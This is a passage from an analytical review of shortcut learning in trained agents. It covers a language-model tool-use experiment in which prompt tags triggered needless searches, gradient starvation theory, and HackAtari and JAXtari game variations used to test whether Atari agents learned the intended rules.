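Each run added one tag to one half of the questions. Three tags had some association with search: a web-index reference, the word "reference" in brackets, and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. Three others, such as the header of a Python notebook, suggested code. After training models with a search tag on the factual questions, Yang and colleagues gave each model mathematics problems with and without the tag. The table shows how many percentage points the tag added to the share of problems on which the model searched. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems that the models had not trained on.

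| Tag on factual questions in training | DeepMath | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index reference | +19.9 | +39.2 |
| Answer-tag instruction | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| "Reference" in brackets | +7.7 | +20.1 |

In models trained without any tag, the same tags added at most 1.8 points. The needless searches also sometimes hurt accuracy. The model trained with the answer-tag instruction solved 93.4% of the GSM8K problems without the instruction and 81.6% with it.

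**Correlation.** For the answer-tag instruction, Yang and colleagues varied the share of tagged training questions that were factual. The tag raised the search rate on DeepMath by 21.7 points when the share was 100%, 12.1 points at 90% and 11.7 points at 80%. The effect was zero at 70% and no more than about 2 points at 60% and 50%. On GSM8K, it fell from 8.4 points at 80% to zero at 70%.

The shortcut was absent when 70% of tagged questions were factual, even though the tag was still informative. One likely reason is that the other 30% were mathematics problems, on which the model could learn that searching doesn't help. Pong offers few such counterexamples because the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely. The exact threshold is uncertain because each data point comes from a single training run with one tag.

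The code tags, which Yang and colleagues planted in the mathematics problems, produced no comparable shortcut. When the researchers counted needless Python calls on factual questions, no tag added more than 1.4 points beyond its effect on a model trained without it. They attribute the difference to competence, since accuracy on validation questions rose from about 45% to 75% for the factual half but stayed at 45–50% for mathematics. They think a model attaches a cue to a tool only if it has learned to use that tool well.

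Improvement during training may explain which cue the model learned better than competence does. Before training, the model was better at mathematics, answering 58% of the DeepMath problems correctly and about 25% of the factual test questions. But searching raised the reward on the factual questions, so training reinforced searching and could also reinforce a tag present on all those questions as a cue to search. The reward improved little on mathematics, so there was little to reinforce a cue there. This resembles the latent policy gradient model, in which a cue gains value only while there is room for improvement.

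A cue's meaning also seems to affect whether an agent learns it. The code tags might have failed because of something about the tags themselves, so Yang and colleagues swapped the code and search tags. With code tags on the factual questions, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points, even though the model had learned to search. With search tags on the mathematics problems, needless Python calls hardly changed. A strong shortcut thus appeared only when the model had improved at the task and the tag's meaning suited the tool. The language model presumably learned to associate these meanings with the tools during its earlier training on text, much as the maze agents carried their old preferences into a new stage.

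The evidence on meaning is less clear than the evidence on correlation. The answer-tag instruction had the largest effect on DeepMath, even though it doesn't mention searching. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model associates this format with systems that look up documents. The model improved on only one of the two tasks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of improvement from the effects of other differences between searching and running code. Training on mathematics problems at which the model improves would help to separate them.

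Yang and colleagues removed the shortcut by making the reward depend on the choice of tool as well as the answer. They used a second language model, GPT-5 Nano, to judge whether each call was necessary, meaning that a competent model couldn't answer the question without it. Each unnecessary call reduced the reward by 0.5, so two of them cancelled the reward for a correct answer. With this penalty, the models searched on at most 0.3% of tagged mathematics problems. Their accuracy on tagged GSM8K problems was about 92%, compared with 82–86% without the penalty.

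A real advantage of the judge is that it doesn't need information about which cue is misleading. But Yang and colleagues report results for the penalised models only on mathematics, where the right number of searches is close to zero. A model that had stopped searching would do just as well on these tests. Search rates and accuracy on factual questions would show whether the penalty taught the model when to search or just made it search less.

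### Gradient starvation as a possible cause

Blocking in the mazes resembles a known effect in classifiers. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) analyse how a dominant cue can suppress the learning of others. Their example is a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network that learns to follow the arrows stops making errors on the book, so it gets no further training signal for learning chess.

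The effect follows from the loss function. Classifiers usually minimise the cross-entropy, which for two classes is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where the margin m measures how strongly the network's output favours the correct class. Each example's contribution to the weight update is scaled by 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.018 at a margin of 4. Once an easy cue has produced a large margin, the example barely contributes to learning any other cue, however informative that cue is.

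Formally, cue 1 starves cue 2 if making cue 1 stronger lowers the network's final response to cue 2:

dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0

Here s₁ is the strength of cue 1 and z₂* is the response to cue 2 at the end of training. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens when cue 1 is stronger and the two cues are coupled through the training examples. The proof covers two cues, two classes and networks wide enough to behave almost linearly in their weights. Hermann and colleagues object that this notion of strength mixes predictivity with salience.

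Pezeshki and colleagues also tested a remedy, spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs so that no cue can make the network too confident. In one test, networks classified handwritten digits as low or high. Colour agreed with the label for 80% or 90% of the training digits but only 10% of the test digits. An ordinary network got 23.7% of the test digits right, and one with the penalty got 68.4%, although the researchers tuned the penalty using test data. The network with the penalty still learned the colour cue, but it also learned the shapes.

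Policy-gradient training can starve cues in a similar way. If the right action earns 1 and the only alternative earns 0, the push towards the right action is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its current probability. That product shrinks towards zero as the agent becomes reliable, whichever cue made it so. The same factor appears in the gradient of Brown and Young's model. (*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) uses the term for something else, groups of sampled answers that all earn the same reward and therefore provide no gradient.)

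The maze experiments support this account only indirectly. Brown and Young note that blocking is consistent with gradient starvation, but they didn't measure gradients or try spectral decoupling. They also mention loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to learn new things as training continues. Plasticity loss alone should impair learning in the second stage whatever the first goal was, but agents learned the new cue much less well when the two goals shared another cue. This favours gradient starvation or a similar mechanism. However, the theory concerns cues that compete from the start of training, and in the blocking experiments agents began learning one cue before they encountered the other.

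The tool-use experiments test this explanation less directly. If a model failed to learn from the content of the questions because the tag already indicated when to search, it should search too little on factual questions without the tag. Yang and colleagues don't report how often their models did so.

Starvation may not be the only cause of shortcut learning, even where it occurs. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks trained with a squared-error loss on clustered examples. The networks learned cues shared by the larger clusters faster, and these cues kept more influence after training, provided that the examples within each cluster varied. The bias toward these cues could persist even with spectral decoupling. A cue that is common in training can therefore dominate without starving the others. This may matter for value-based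 algorithms such as DQN, which also learn by reducing prediction errors.

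## Testing for shortcuts by changing the game

The Pong opponent follows a simple program, so researchers could guess which cue the agents were using and break the link between that cue and the right move. In most games, nobody knows in advance what an agent relies on. For a more general test, Blüml and colleagues propose training an agent on the original game, changing one element without making the game harder, and seeing whether the score falls.

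This test differs from earlier work because it makes the game easier. Farebrother and colleagues showed in 2018 that DQN agents do badly on harder versions of the games they trained on. But an agent that has learned exactly the right rule may also lose points when a game gets harder, so a drop may only show that the agent adapts poorly. On an easier version, the right rule should earn at least as much as before, so if the score drops, the agent was probably following some other rule.

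Blüml and colleagues count a variation of a game as a simplification if people keep or improve their score on it. This is more objective than a designer's opinion, but human scores are only a proxy for the two conditions the argument depends on, which are that the intended rule still works and that the agent can still see what it needs to apply it. Most of the test's weaknesses come from cases where people do well but one of these conditions fails.

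### Two tools for changing Atari games

HackAtari, which froze the Pong opponent by editing the console's memory, can alter many other games in the same way. In *Freeway*, the player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic. Memory cells 77 to 86 hold the cars' colours, and cells 33 to 43 control their movement. Setting all the colour cells to 0 turns every car black, and setting all the movement cells to a single shared value makes the cars drive in a column at the same speed.

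Delfosse and colleagues released HackAtari in 2024 with 50 variations of 16 games, and by 2025 it had over 224 variations of more than 33 games. Four of them give an idea of the range:

- In *Freeway*, all the cars stop. Crossing becomes trivial.
- In *Kangaroo*, the monkeys and the falling coconuts disappear, so the mother kangaroo can climb safely to her joey.
- In *Space Invaders*, the shields that protect the player move one or three pixels to the right. Many people wouldn't notice.
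- In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the maze has a different layout, but the dots and ghosts work as before.

Memory edits can change only what a game stores in memory, and they mostly disable game elements or hold them still. In *Kangaroo*, HackAtari can remove the monkeys but can't move the ladders, because the game doesn't store the ladders' positions in memory.

JAXtari, by Delfosse and colleagues, avoids this limit. Its developers rewrote 45 games from scratch in JAX, a Python library that runs numerical code on graphics processors. Researchers can edit the pictures as well as the rules, although some games don't have ready-made modifications yet. In *Kangaroo*, the existing modifications mirror the positions of the ladders, add a fourth ladder to each level, or draw the monkeys as chickens. In *Frostbite*, where the player hops across ice floes to build an igloo, one modification turns the fish from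 a bonus into a penalty.

A JAXtari modification can replace part of the game's code before the game starts, for instance by swapping the function that controls the monkeys for one that does nothing. Or it can overwrite the game's state after every step, which is closer to what HackAtari does. JAXtari is fast enough to train PPO agents on 100 million steps in under an hour on a single graphics processor, so a researcher who suspects a new shortcut can train and test agents in one working session.

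However, the copies may still differ slightly from the original games in timing or collisions. Agents trained on the original games also don't transfer directly to the copies, so researchers have to train new ones. To keep the differences small, the developers had one language model compile each game's rules from manuals and another compare the code with those rules. People then played both versions side by side. In *Frostbite*, for example, reversing the direction of an ice floe normally removes a block from the igloo, but in the new code it didn't once the igloo was complete. The compiled rules didn't mention this exception, but people confirmed that the original game has it too.

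### Measuring the change

Raw scores from different games aren't comparable. A good score is about 20 in Pong and many thousands in *Seaquest*. The usual remedy is the human-normalised score:

HNS = (A − R) / |H − R|

A is the agent's average score, R is a random player's and H is a human expert's. A value of 0 means the agent plays no better than chance, and 1 means it matches the expert. On Pong, the reference scores are 14.6 for a professional games tester and −20.7 for random play. The DQN agents that Blüml and colleagues tested scored 19, which gives 39.7 / 35.3, or 1.12. Nobody has collected expert scores for the variations, so the agent's scores on those are still compared with the expert's score on the original game.

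Atari scores also vary a lot between attempts, and a few lucky games can pull up an ordinary average. Blüml and colleagues therefore use the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores. With n scores in ascending order, and n divisible by four, it is

IQM = (2/n) × (x₍ₙ/₄₊₁₎ + ⋯ + x₍₃ₙ/₄₎)

If eight games end with scores of 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 100, the ordinary mean is 15.9, which is not close to any of the scores. The interquartile mean drops the two lowest and two highest scores and averages 3, 4, 5 and 6, giving 4.5.

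The main measure for the test itself is performance change:

PC = [(M_var − R_var) − (M_orig − R_orig)] / |M_orig − R_orig|

M is the player's score and R is a random player's, each on the variation and on the original game. Subtracting R matters because a variation can also change what a player earns by doing nothing sensible. The DQN agents' score of 19 on normal Pong fell to −15 against the frozen opponent, while random play scored −20.62 on both. The agents were therefore 39.62 points above random play on the original and 5.62 points above it on the variation:

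PC = (5.62 − 39.62) / 39.62 = −0.86

They lost 86% of their advantage over random play. Without the correction, the result would be −179%, which has no obvious meaning. A PC of 0 means no change, −100% means the agent has dropped to the level of random play, and +100% means its advantage has doubled.

The measure becomes unstable when the original score is close to random play. In one variation of *Bowling*, only the top two pins count. PPO agents' raw score rose from 67 to 80, but their performance change was −369%, because random play scored 90.4 on the variation and, according to the paper's table, 63.1 on the original. The 63.1 is probably a mistake, because an older reference score for random play on the original is 23.1, and random play scored 24.3 on another variation. With 23.1, the change would be −124%. The agents did worse than random play on the variation, but the size of the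 measured drop depends mostly on which random-play score is used for the original.

Subtracting the random-play score also can't correct for a change in the scale of the scores. In *Asterix*, the player collects objects and avoids lyres. One variation turns the character into Obelix and raises the random-play score from 219 to 2,063 points, so the same quality of play earns far more. People's performance change was about +1,500%, but measured as a multiple of random play, their score rose only from 6.2 to 9.9. For agents that get worse, the larger scale hides part of the loss. DQN's performance change was −82%, but its score fell from 47 times random play to less than twice.

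### The human study

To check that their variations were simplifications, Blüml and colleagues recruited adults fluent in English through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Their average age was 33. Each participant practised one of 15 games in its original form for 10 to 15 minutes, then took a 15-minute test on it and another on one variation. They received £7, plus up to £3 depending on their scores in both tests.

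The paper is inconsistent about how many people took part, though the groups were small by either count. According to the appendix, 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions for technical problems or for no longer actively playing. The set-up description also gives 128, but the results section gives 134, with at least eight per game.

The table shows the average scores. The last column applies the formula for performance change to these averages.

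| Game | Variation | Random play, original → variation | People, original → variation | People's performance change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | Player becomes Obelix | 219 → 2,063 | 1,358 → 20,384 | +1,509% |
| RiverRaid | Shooting only when necessary | 1,534 → 520 | 2,407 → 13,223 | +1,355% |
| Frostbite | Ice floes aligned and still | 71 → 8 | 1,373 → 7,540 | +479% |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 0 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 | +429% |
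| Seaquest | No enemies | 70 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 | +377% |
| Amidar | Player becomes a paint roller | 1.6 → 1.3 | 115 → 360 | +218% |
| Bowling | Only the top two pins | 63 → 90 | 110 → 192 | +118% |
| Freeway | Cars stopped | 0 → 0.5 | 17.7 → 35.8 | +99% |
| Space Invaders | Shields moved three pixels | 138 → 126 | 238 → 287 | +61% |
| Pong | Opponent freezes | −20.6 → −20.6 | −15.2 → −12.2 | +55% |
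| Boxing | Player coloured red | 1.5 → 1.1 | −2.8 → −0.9 | +53% |
| Breakout | Ball and paddle coloured red | 1.3 → 1.0 | 8.4 → 10.3 | +32% |
| StarGunner | No mountains | 675 → 656 | 2,436 → 2,937 | +30% |
| BankHeist | Two extra police cars | 13 → 0 | 269 → 242 | −5% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 244 → 202 | 997 → 674 | −37% |

Blüml and colleagues summarise this as large gains on 11 games, smaller gains on *Breakout* and *StarGunner*, a slight drop on *BankHeist* and a clear drop on *Ms. Pac-Man*. Some of the gains are less certain than their percentages suggest. The 95% confidence intervals for the two scores are clearly separated on only six games: *Asterix*, *RiverRaid*, *Kangaroo*, *Seaquest*, *Freeway* and *Bowling*. The same people played both versions, so comparing each person's two scores could be more sensitive. On *Boxing*, people scored below random play on both versions.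 The *Bowling* gain shrinks from 118% to 17% if the older random score is correct.

Several features of the study favour people's performance on the variations. Everyone played the variation last, after at least 25 minutes on the original, and no group played the original twice, so the effect of practice alone is unknown. Tiredness would have the opposite effect. People could also keep learning during their 15 minutes on the variation, whereas the agents were tested zero-shot, with no further training.

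People also had information that agents lack. Their instructions explained the game's aim and controls, and an example screen for *Freeway* includes the line "All cars are stopped." A pixel agent has to work out the aim from the reward and gets no description of what has changed.

Blüml and colleagues chose beginners because they wanted to measure adaptation, and professional players might do well on any version of any game. But beginners also have more room to improve than a skilled agent. A person who loses at Pong by 15 points can easily gain three, while an agent that already scores 19 out of 21 can hardly gain anything. A fair test would therefore require a skilled agent to keep its score, not to match people's percentage gains.

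### When people do worse too

Given these results, the variations of *BankHeist* and *Ms. Pac-Man* don't meet the paper's own definition of a simplification. In *BankHeist*, the player robs banks and escapes the police. The variation replaces two of the banks with police cars that constantly chase the player, but gives a larger reward for each robbery. Blüml and colleagues reply that this can help or hurt, depending on how well a person escapes. That seems right, and the 5% drop is too small to mean much. But this dependence on escaping also makes the variation a poor test for shortcuts, because an agent that loses points may simply be bad at escaping.

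For *Ms. Pac-Man*, they suggest that people got tired, since it is one of the more stressful games and most players' scores had already slipped a little between practice and the first test. They also suggest that people may have learned a safe route that doesn't work in the new maze, which would be something like a shortcut. An earlier test in the HackAtari paper, with as few as three players per game, found the opposite, with people averaging 4,592 points on the original maze and 6,149 on a different one. Blüml and colleagues still count all 15 variations as simplifications, and point out that all the agents lost much more than people did. It seems safer to leave these two variations out when arguing from simplifications, and to treat the new maze as a test of adaptation.

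On a poster about the work, Blüml and colleagues divide the 15 variations into "Strict Simplification" and "No Difficulty Change". This is more careful than calling them all easier, and it fits the test, which only requires the changed game to be no harder than the original.

For the human study, the researchers picked 15 variations on which most agents' scores fell and on which they expected people to do at least as well. The results can show that simplifications sometimes lower agents' scores, but not how often. The agents were tested on 32 variations of 17 games, so people never played more than half of them, and the claim that people find those no harder rests only on how they were designed.

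### When the points disappear

Some variations make a game easier for people by removing dangers that were also a source of points. Delfosse and colleagues calculate that fighting monkeys in *Kangaroo* earns 4.5 times as much as pursuing the goal in the game's manual. An agent that has learned to stand and punch has no way to earn points once the monkeys are gone, and PPO agents scored zero in that variation.

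This shows that the agents hadn't learned to rescue the joey, but not that they had relied on a misleading cue, since they did what the reward favoured. Blüml and colleagues describe *Kangaroo* as a case of mismatched goals between agents and people, which is more accurate than calling it a shortcut.

*Seaquest* has the same problem. The player commands a submarine, shoots enemies and rescues divers. Without enemies, people more than quadrupled their score, presumably by collecting divers undisturbed, but an agent that scored by shooting can no longer earn those points. In *RiverRaid*, the variation stops the player from shooting unless an obstacle is otherwise unavoidable, and random play loses two thirds of its score. An agent with the right rule for the original game, where shooting earns points, might do badly on either variation.

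A useful check is to train new agents on the variation itself. If they also fail, the variation isn't easy for that learning algorithm, whatever people make of it. The HackAtari paper reports this check for PPO agents trained for 10 million frames:

| Game and variation | Trained and tested on original | Trained on original, tested on variation | Trained and tested on variation | People, original → variation |
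|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 → 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 → 50,000 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 → 6,149 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 → 726 |
| Boxing, right arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 → −12.8 |

In *Kangaroo* and *Donkey Kong*, agents scored zero even when they had trained only on the easier version. The reward comes only after a long climb, and they never found it. Delfosse and colleagues make the same point about the agents trained on the original games, which had never received a reward for safely reaching the end of the level. When the researchers started the kangaroo on a random floor, sometimes close to the joey, agents did learn to reach the joey. An agent that hasn't learned the route would therefore be expected to score zero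 on these two variations, whether or not it relies on a shortcut.

The *Ms. Pac-Man* result is more informative because PPO learns the new maze about as easily as the old one, so the drop to 456 must come from what the agents learned in the original maze. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the agents follow a remembered pattern instead of navigating. PPO also learns the one-armed boxer version about as easily as the original game, but people did worse on that version. Comparing how easily PPO learns the two versions can therefore supplement the human study but not replace it.

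### When the picture is unfamiliar

A network may also fail because it has never seen anything like the new picture. Blüml and colleagues argue that simplifications avoid this ambiguity. They reason that if people adapt easily and the agent doesn't, the agent had not learned to choose its actions for the right reasons. In a footnote, they define intelligence, as used in their title, as the ability to adapt to structural simplifications. Their results are strong evidence that agents lack this ability. But people come to the test after a lifetime of seeing things change colour or stop moving. Their success shows that the variation is easy with that experience, but not that a network would cope if it had learned the right rule from only one version of the game.

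The recoloured games show the difficulty best. When the ball and paddle in *Breakout* turned red, PPO agents' average score fell from 391 to 4. The networks receive grey images, so the agents may have depended on the ball's brightness, a superficial cue. But any agent that plays *Breakout* from pixels has to find the ball by its appearance. An agent could follow the right rule, moving the paddle to where the ball will land, and still fail because it no longer detects the ball. Retraining that agent to recognise a red ball might be enough to fix this failure of perception.

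Comparing two variations of the same game can narrow down the explanation. When all the blocks in *Breakout* turned red instead, the same agents scored 413, slightly more than usual, so unfamiliar colours alone don't lower their scores. Changing the appearance of the ball or paddle does, but we still can't tell whether the agents learned a bad rule or failed to detect the changed object.

Changes that barely alter the picture are better evidence. Moving the shields in *Space Invaders* by three pixels moves them only about one and a half pixels in the network's input, because the 160-pixel-wide screen is shrunk to 84. This still cut DQN agents' scores from 4,173 to 475, and a one-pixel shift cut them to 1,314. The enemies look and behave as before, so general unfamiliarity is an unlikely explanation. The agents probably used the shields' exact positions to decide where to stand or when to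 shoot. But networks can be sensitive to tiny changes for other reasons, and the scores don't show which decisions went wrong.

Variations that change how objects move are harder to interpret. In the original *Freeway*, cars never stop, so waiting for a nearby car to pass is a sensible rule. If a car has stopped just short of the chicken's path, an agent that follows this rule will wait forever. One could call this a shortcut, because the agent treats the car's position as a sign of danger even though the four frames the network receives show that the car isn't moving. One could also say that the agent learned a good rule for moving traffic and was tested on a situation the rule doesn't fit. The agent's behaviour would be more informative here than its score, because an agent that waits at the kerb has a different problem from one that moves up and down aimlessly.

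Blüml and colleagues acknowledge that the variations have no common scale of difficulty, which makes the size of a performance drop hard to interpret. They also worry that if the benchmark becomes popular, developers will tailor agents to its particular variations. They hope that having enough variations of each game would prevent this, as long as agents train only on the original.

In the JAXtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues warn that some modifications are not meaningful tests of generalisation because they change the objective, the difficulty or the best way to play. They advise researchers to report changes to visuals, dynamics and rewards separately, and to separate simplifications from harder versions. They also recommend reporting the original and modified scores alongside the performance change, which would reveal cases like *Bowling*, where the raw score rises but the performance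 change is strongly negative.

This advice would split the 15 variations into several groups. *Boxing* and *Breakout* change only colours, so they mainly test perception. The frozen *Pong* opponent and the stopped cars change the dynamics but not the scoring. *BankHeist* changes both the dangers and the reward for a robbery, so a drop in performance there can't be attributed to either. JAXtari lets researchers separate such changes by editing the reward without altering the rest of the game. But its developers haven't tested people on the new variations, so it is still a matter of judgement whether these are simplifications in the sense relevant to the argument.

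## How pixel agents trained with different algorithms fare

*Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) provided some of the earliest evidence that Atari agents fail on changed games. It tested DQN on the alternative modes that come with many Atari games and concluded that DQN overspecialises to the version it trained on. Two standard ways of discouraging this, dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and a penalty on large weights, helped DQN learn more general features. The study covered only DQN, so another learning rule might have avoided the problem.

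Delfosse, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, who also ran the human study, trained agents with six algorithms: DQN and its descendants C51, Munchausen DQN and i-DQN, and the policy-gradient methods PPO and IMPALA. They trained the pixel-based agents only on the original games, then tested them zero-shot on 32 variations of 17 games. Each score is an interquartile mean over 30 episodes and three random seeds. C51 has no results for five of the games, including *Amidar* and *Space Invaders*.

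### Most algorithms fail on most games

The table gives three summaries. The first is the average fall in human-normalised score from the researchers' poster, where a fall of 1 is as large as the gap between random play and a professional games tester. The other two are counts, calculated from the raw scores, of the games on which an algorithm lost more than half of its advantage over random play. They use the 15 variations from the human study. The last column leaves out seven of these because they are doubtful tests for shortcuts:

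- People did no better on the variations of *BankHeist* and *Ms. Pac-Man*.
- The variations of *Kangaroo*, *Seaquest* and *RiverRaid* take away a source of points.
- The scores on *Bowling* and *Asterix* are hard to compare with the originals.

| Algorithm | Average fall in human-normalised score | Lost more than half, all games | Lost more than half, without the doubtful games |
|---|---|---|---|
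| DQN | 1.3 | 14 of 15 | 7 of 8 |
| C51 | 1.4 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 6 |
| Munchausen DQN | 1.4 | 12 of 15 | 7 of 8 |
| i-DQN | 1.0 | 13 of 15 | 7 of 8 |
| PPO | 1.2 | 13 of 15 | 6 of 8 |
| IMPALA | 0.5 | 10 of 15 | 4 of 8 |

IMPALA does best on all three measures but still fails often. One of its ten large losses is on *Bowling*. Its raw score there rose from 45 to 62, but random play scores 90 on that variation.

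The average fall probably overstates IMPALA's advantage, because an agent that starts with a low score can't fall as far. IMPALA had the lowest score of any algorithm tested on six of the 15 original games. In *Seaquest*, for example, it scored 951, while Munchausen DQN scored 18,170, and both lost over 90% on the variation. The counts avoid this problem by measuring each loss relative to the agent's own starting score. They also show that IMPALA's advantage is clearest on the games that are better tests.

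### Changes that defeat every algorithm

On 13 of the 32 variations, every algorithm tested lost more than half its raw score. Some of these losses are easy to explain without shortcut learning. In one variation of *RiverRaid*, shooting a fuel depot subtracts 80 points instead of adding 20, so an agent that plays exactly as before will score less. The agents' failure in all three changed *Ms. Pac-Man* mazes may only show that they adapt poorly to new layouts.

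In a variation of *Frostbite* that lines up the ice floes and stops them, people's average score rose more than fivefold, but every agent's score fell. The four value-based algorithms scored between 5,165 and 8,349 on the original game and no more than 198 on the variation. PPO and IMPALA had learned little on the original, scoring about 300 points each, and fell to 9 and 0. The floes look the same in both versions, so the agents should still be able to see them. The agents' jumps presumably depended on how the floes usually move or where they usually are. As with the stopped cars in *Freeway*, one could call that a shortcut or a sensible rule for moving floes.

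Several of the other universal failures occur after a change of colour. The table below gives raw scores on the original game and the variation for six cases.

| Variation | DQN | C51 | Munchausen DQN | i-DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 77 → −7 | 95 → −2 | 96 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout, ball and paddle coloured red | 123 → 4 | 41 → 2 | 284 → 15 | 259 → 8 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
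| Breakout, all blocks coloured red | 123 → 144 | 41 → 23 | 284 → 261 | 259 → 103 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Pong, opponent freezes | 19 → −15 | 5 → −13 | 20 → −16 | 19 → −18 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| FishingDerby, fish on different sides | 32 → −90 | 5 → −84 | 42 → −94 | 32 → 20 | 41 → −98 | 34 → 27 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | not tested | 6,183 → 820 | 3,225 → 1,037 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

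In *Boxing*, agents that had come close to a knockout win, which takes 100 points, did no better than random play once their own boxer was red. This is the clearest failure shared by all six algorithms, because the rules and movements were unchanged. The agents probably failed to recognise their own boxer, and the result does not show that all six algorithms had learned the same wrong way to box.

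A second variation of *Boxing* supports this reading, at least for IMPALA. When the two boxers swapped positions but kept their colours, IMPALA scored 94, the same as on the original game. Its agents could evidently fight from the other side of the ring as long as they could tell which boxer was which. The other five algorithms scored lower than on the original game, with i-DQN falling from 96 to 67 and C51 from 77 to −16.

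Recolouring *RiverRaid* was even more damaging. The five algorithms tested scored between 11,251 and 17,421 before the change and between 234 and 721 after it, which is worse than random play's score of 1,476.

But colour doesn't always matter so much. When all the cars in *Freeway* turned black, PPO, IMPALA, i-DQN and Munchausen DQN kept at least about three quarters of their scores. Turning the blocks red in *Breakout* hardly affected PPO and Munchausen DQN, but i-DQN's score fell by 60%. PPO's agents seem able to return the ball without looking at the blocks, while i-DQN's agents seem to depend also on how the blocks look.

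### Changes that defeat only some algorithms

Five algorithms collapsed against the frozen *Pong* opponent, but IMPALA's score fell only from 9 to 6. The 95% confidence intervals for its two scores, 7 to 11 and 1 to 10, overlap, so its performance may not have dropped at all. IMPALA was a mediocre player on the normal game, but C51 was weaker, at 5 points, and still fell to −13. This makes it less likely that IMPALA held up only because it had not trained well enough to learn the shortcut.

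The C51 results also give a reason for caution about the IMPALA result. C51 agents lost 18 points here when the opponent froze, but less than three in the study of object-centric attention described earlier. The same algorithm can apparently produce agents that depend heavily on the opponent and agents that don't, perhaps because of training settings or chance. With only three seeds, IMPALA's resilience in *Pong* could prove just as variable.

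*FishingDerby* is the other case where most algorithms fail completely. The player competes with an opponent to catch fish, and the first to 99 points wins, so PPO's score of −98 means that it caught almost nothing. The variation rearranges which fish swim on which side of the lake. People didn't play this variation, so there are no human scores to show that it is a simplification. But IMPALA and i-DQN still beat the opponent, so an agent can learn a policy on the original game that also works on the rearranged one. The other four algorithms learned policies that depended on the fish's original positions.

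When the shields in *Space Invaders* were shifted by three pixels, the value-based algorithms DQN, Munchausen DQN and i-DQN lost between two thirds and nine tenths of their scores. PPO and IMPALA lost less than a third, and the confidence intervals of their original and changed scores overlap. The one-pixel shift that hurt DQN also cut Munchausen DQN's score by more than half, but i-DQN did as well as before. The gap between the value-based algorithms and PPO and IMPALA doesn't appear in *Pong* or *FishingDerby*, where PPO did as badly as DQN.

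We can learn little about an algorithm from a single test, as comparing two variations of one game shows. *Freeway* has two variations in which all the cars stop, but in different places. People played only the first, scoring 35.8. In *Amidar*, a game about covering a grid while avoiding enemies, one variation changes the player's character into a paint roller and another turns every enemy into a pig.

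| Game and version | DQN | C51 | Munchausen DQN | i-DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, original | 27 | 32 | 34 | 33 | 31 | 33 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 7.6 | 35 |
| Freeway, cars stopped at the edge | 6 | 34 | 40 | 0 | 39 | 11 |
| Amidar, original | 867 | not tested | 1,481 | 666 | 1,052 | 1,215 |
| Amidar, player is a paint roller | 71 | not tested | 160 | 529 | 271 | 205 |
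| Amidar, all enemies are pigs | 480 | not tested | 708 | 70 | 1,313 | 1,122 |

In the first version of *Freeway* with stopped cars, IMPALA matched human players and every other algorithm failed. In the second, IMPALA lost two thirds of its score, while C51, Munchausen DQN and PPO did better than on the original game. Whether IMPALA or PPO appears to cope better with stopped traffic therefore depends on which version a researcher tests.

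PPO averaged 7.6 on the first version, with a confidence interval from 0 to 20. This wide range suggests that some games went well and others ended without a single crossing, so the average is not a typical score.

PPO and i-DQN show a similar reversal in *Amidar*. PPO was unaffected when the enemies became pigs but lost about three quarters of its score when its own character became a paint roller. i-DQN kept most of its score as a paint roller but lost nearly 90% of it against the pigs. The two algorithms may have produced agents that rely on different objects, though the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

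i-DQN has another peculiar weakness in *StarGunner*, a shooting game. Removing the mountains cut its score from 55,411 to 9,726, but freezing them in place made almost no difference. It seems to need the mountains on the screen without caring whether they move. DQN and Munchausen DQN, the algorithms most closely related to it, lost less than 15% when the mountains disappeared.

These reversals make it hard to rank the six algorithms by general resistance to shortcuts. IMPALA does better on average, and many of its successes come when familiar objects move differently or appear in new places. But it also failed on changes of this kind, with the still ice floes, the new mazes and the second version of *Freeway*.

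### When scores rise

Some variations raised the agents' scores, a few of them enormously. In *StarGunner*, freezing the flying enemies raised IMPALA's score from 166,881 to 878,106 and DQN's from 59,269 to 235,031. Random play scored slightly lower on this variation than on the original game, so a change in the scoring can't explain these gains. But PPO's score fell from 29,288 to 4,244.

Agents can score higher when a game is simplified, without further training. They may not need to adapt, because the same pattern of flying and shooting might hit more often when the targets keep still. A higher score therefore doesn't prove that an agent has learned the intended rule.

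In *Asterix*, the larger scoring scale of the Obelix variation inflates the gains in raw score. C51's score rose from 7,766 to 81,812, but only from about 36 to 40 times random play. IMPALA's rose from 3,543 to 240,218, or from 16 to 116 times random play. i-DQN's rose from 4,017 to 6,269 but fell relative to random play, from 18 times to 3 times.

Munchausen DQN's result on *Bowling* is the strangest of the increases. It scored 33 points on the original game, among the worst scores, but 181 with only the top two pins in play. Random play scores 90 on this variation, and the other algorithms scored between 26 and 80. Munchausen DQN's agents may have settled on a throw that was poor against a full set of pins but happened to suit the top two.

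### Why IMPALA might do better

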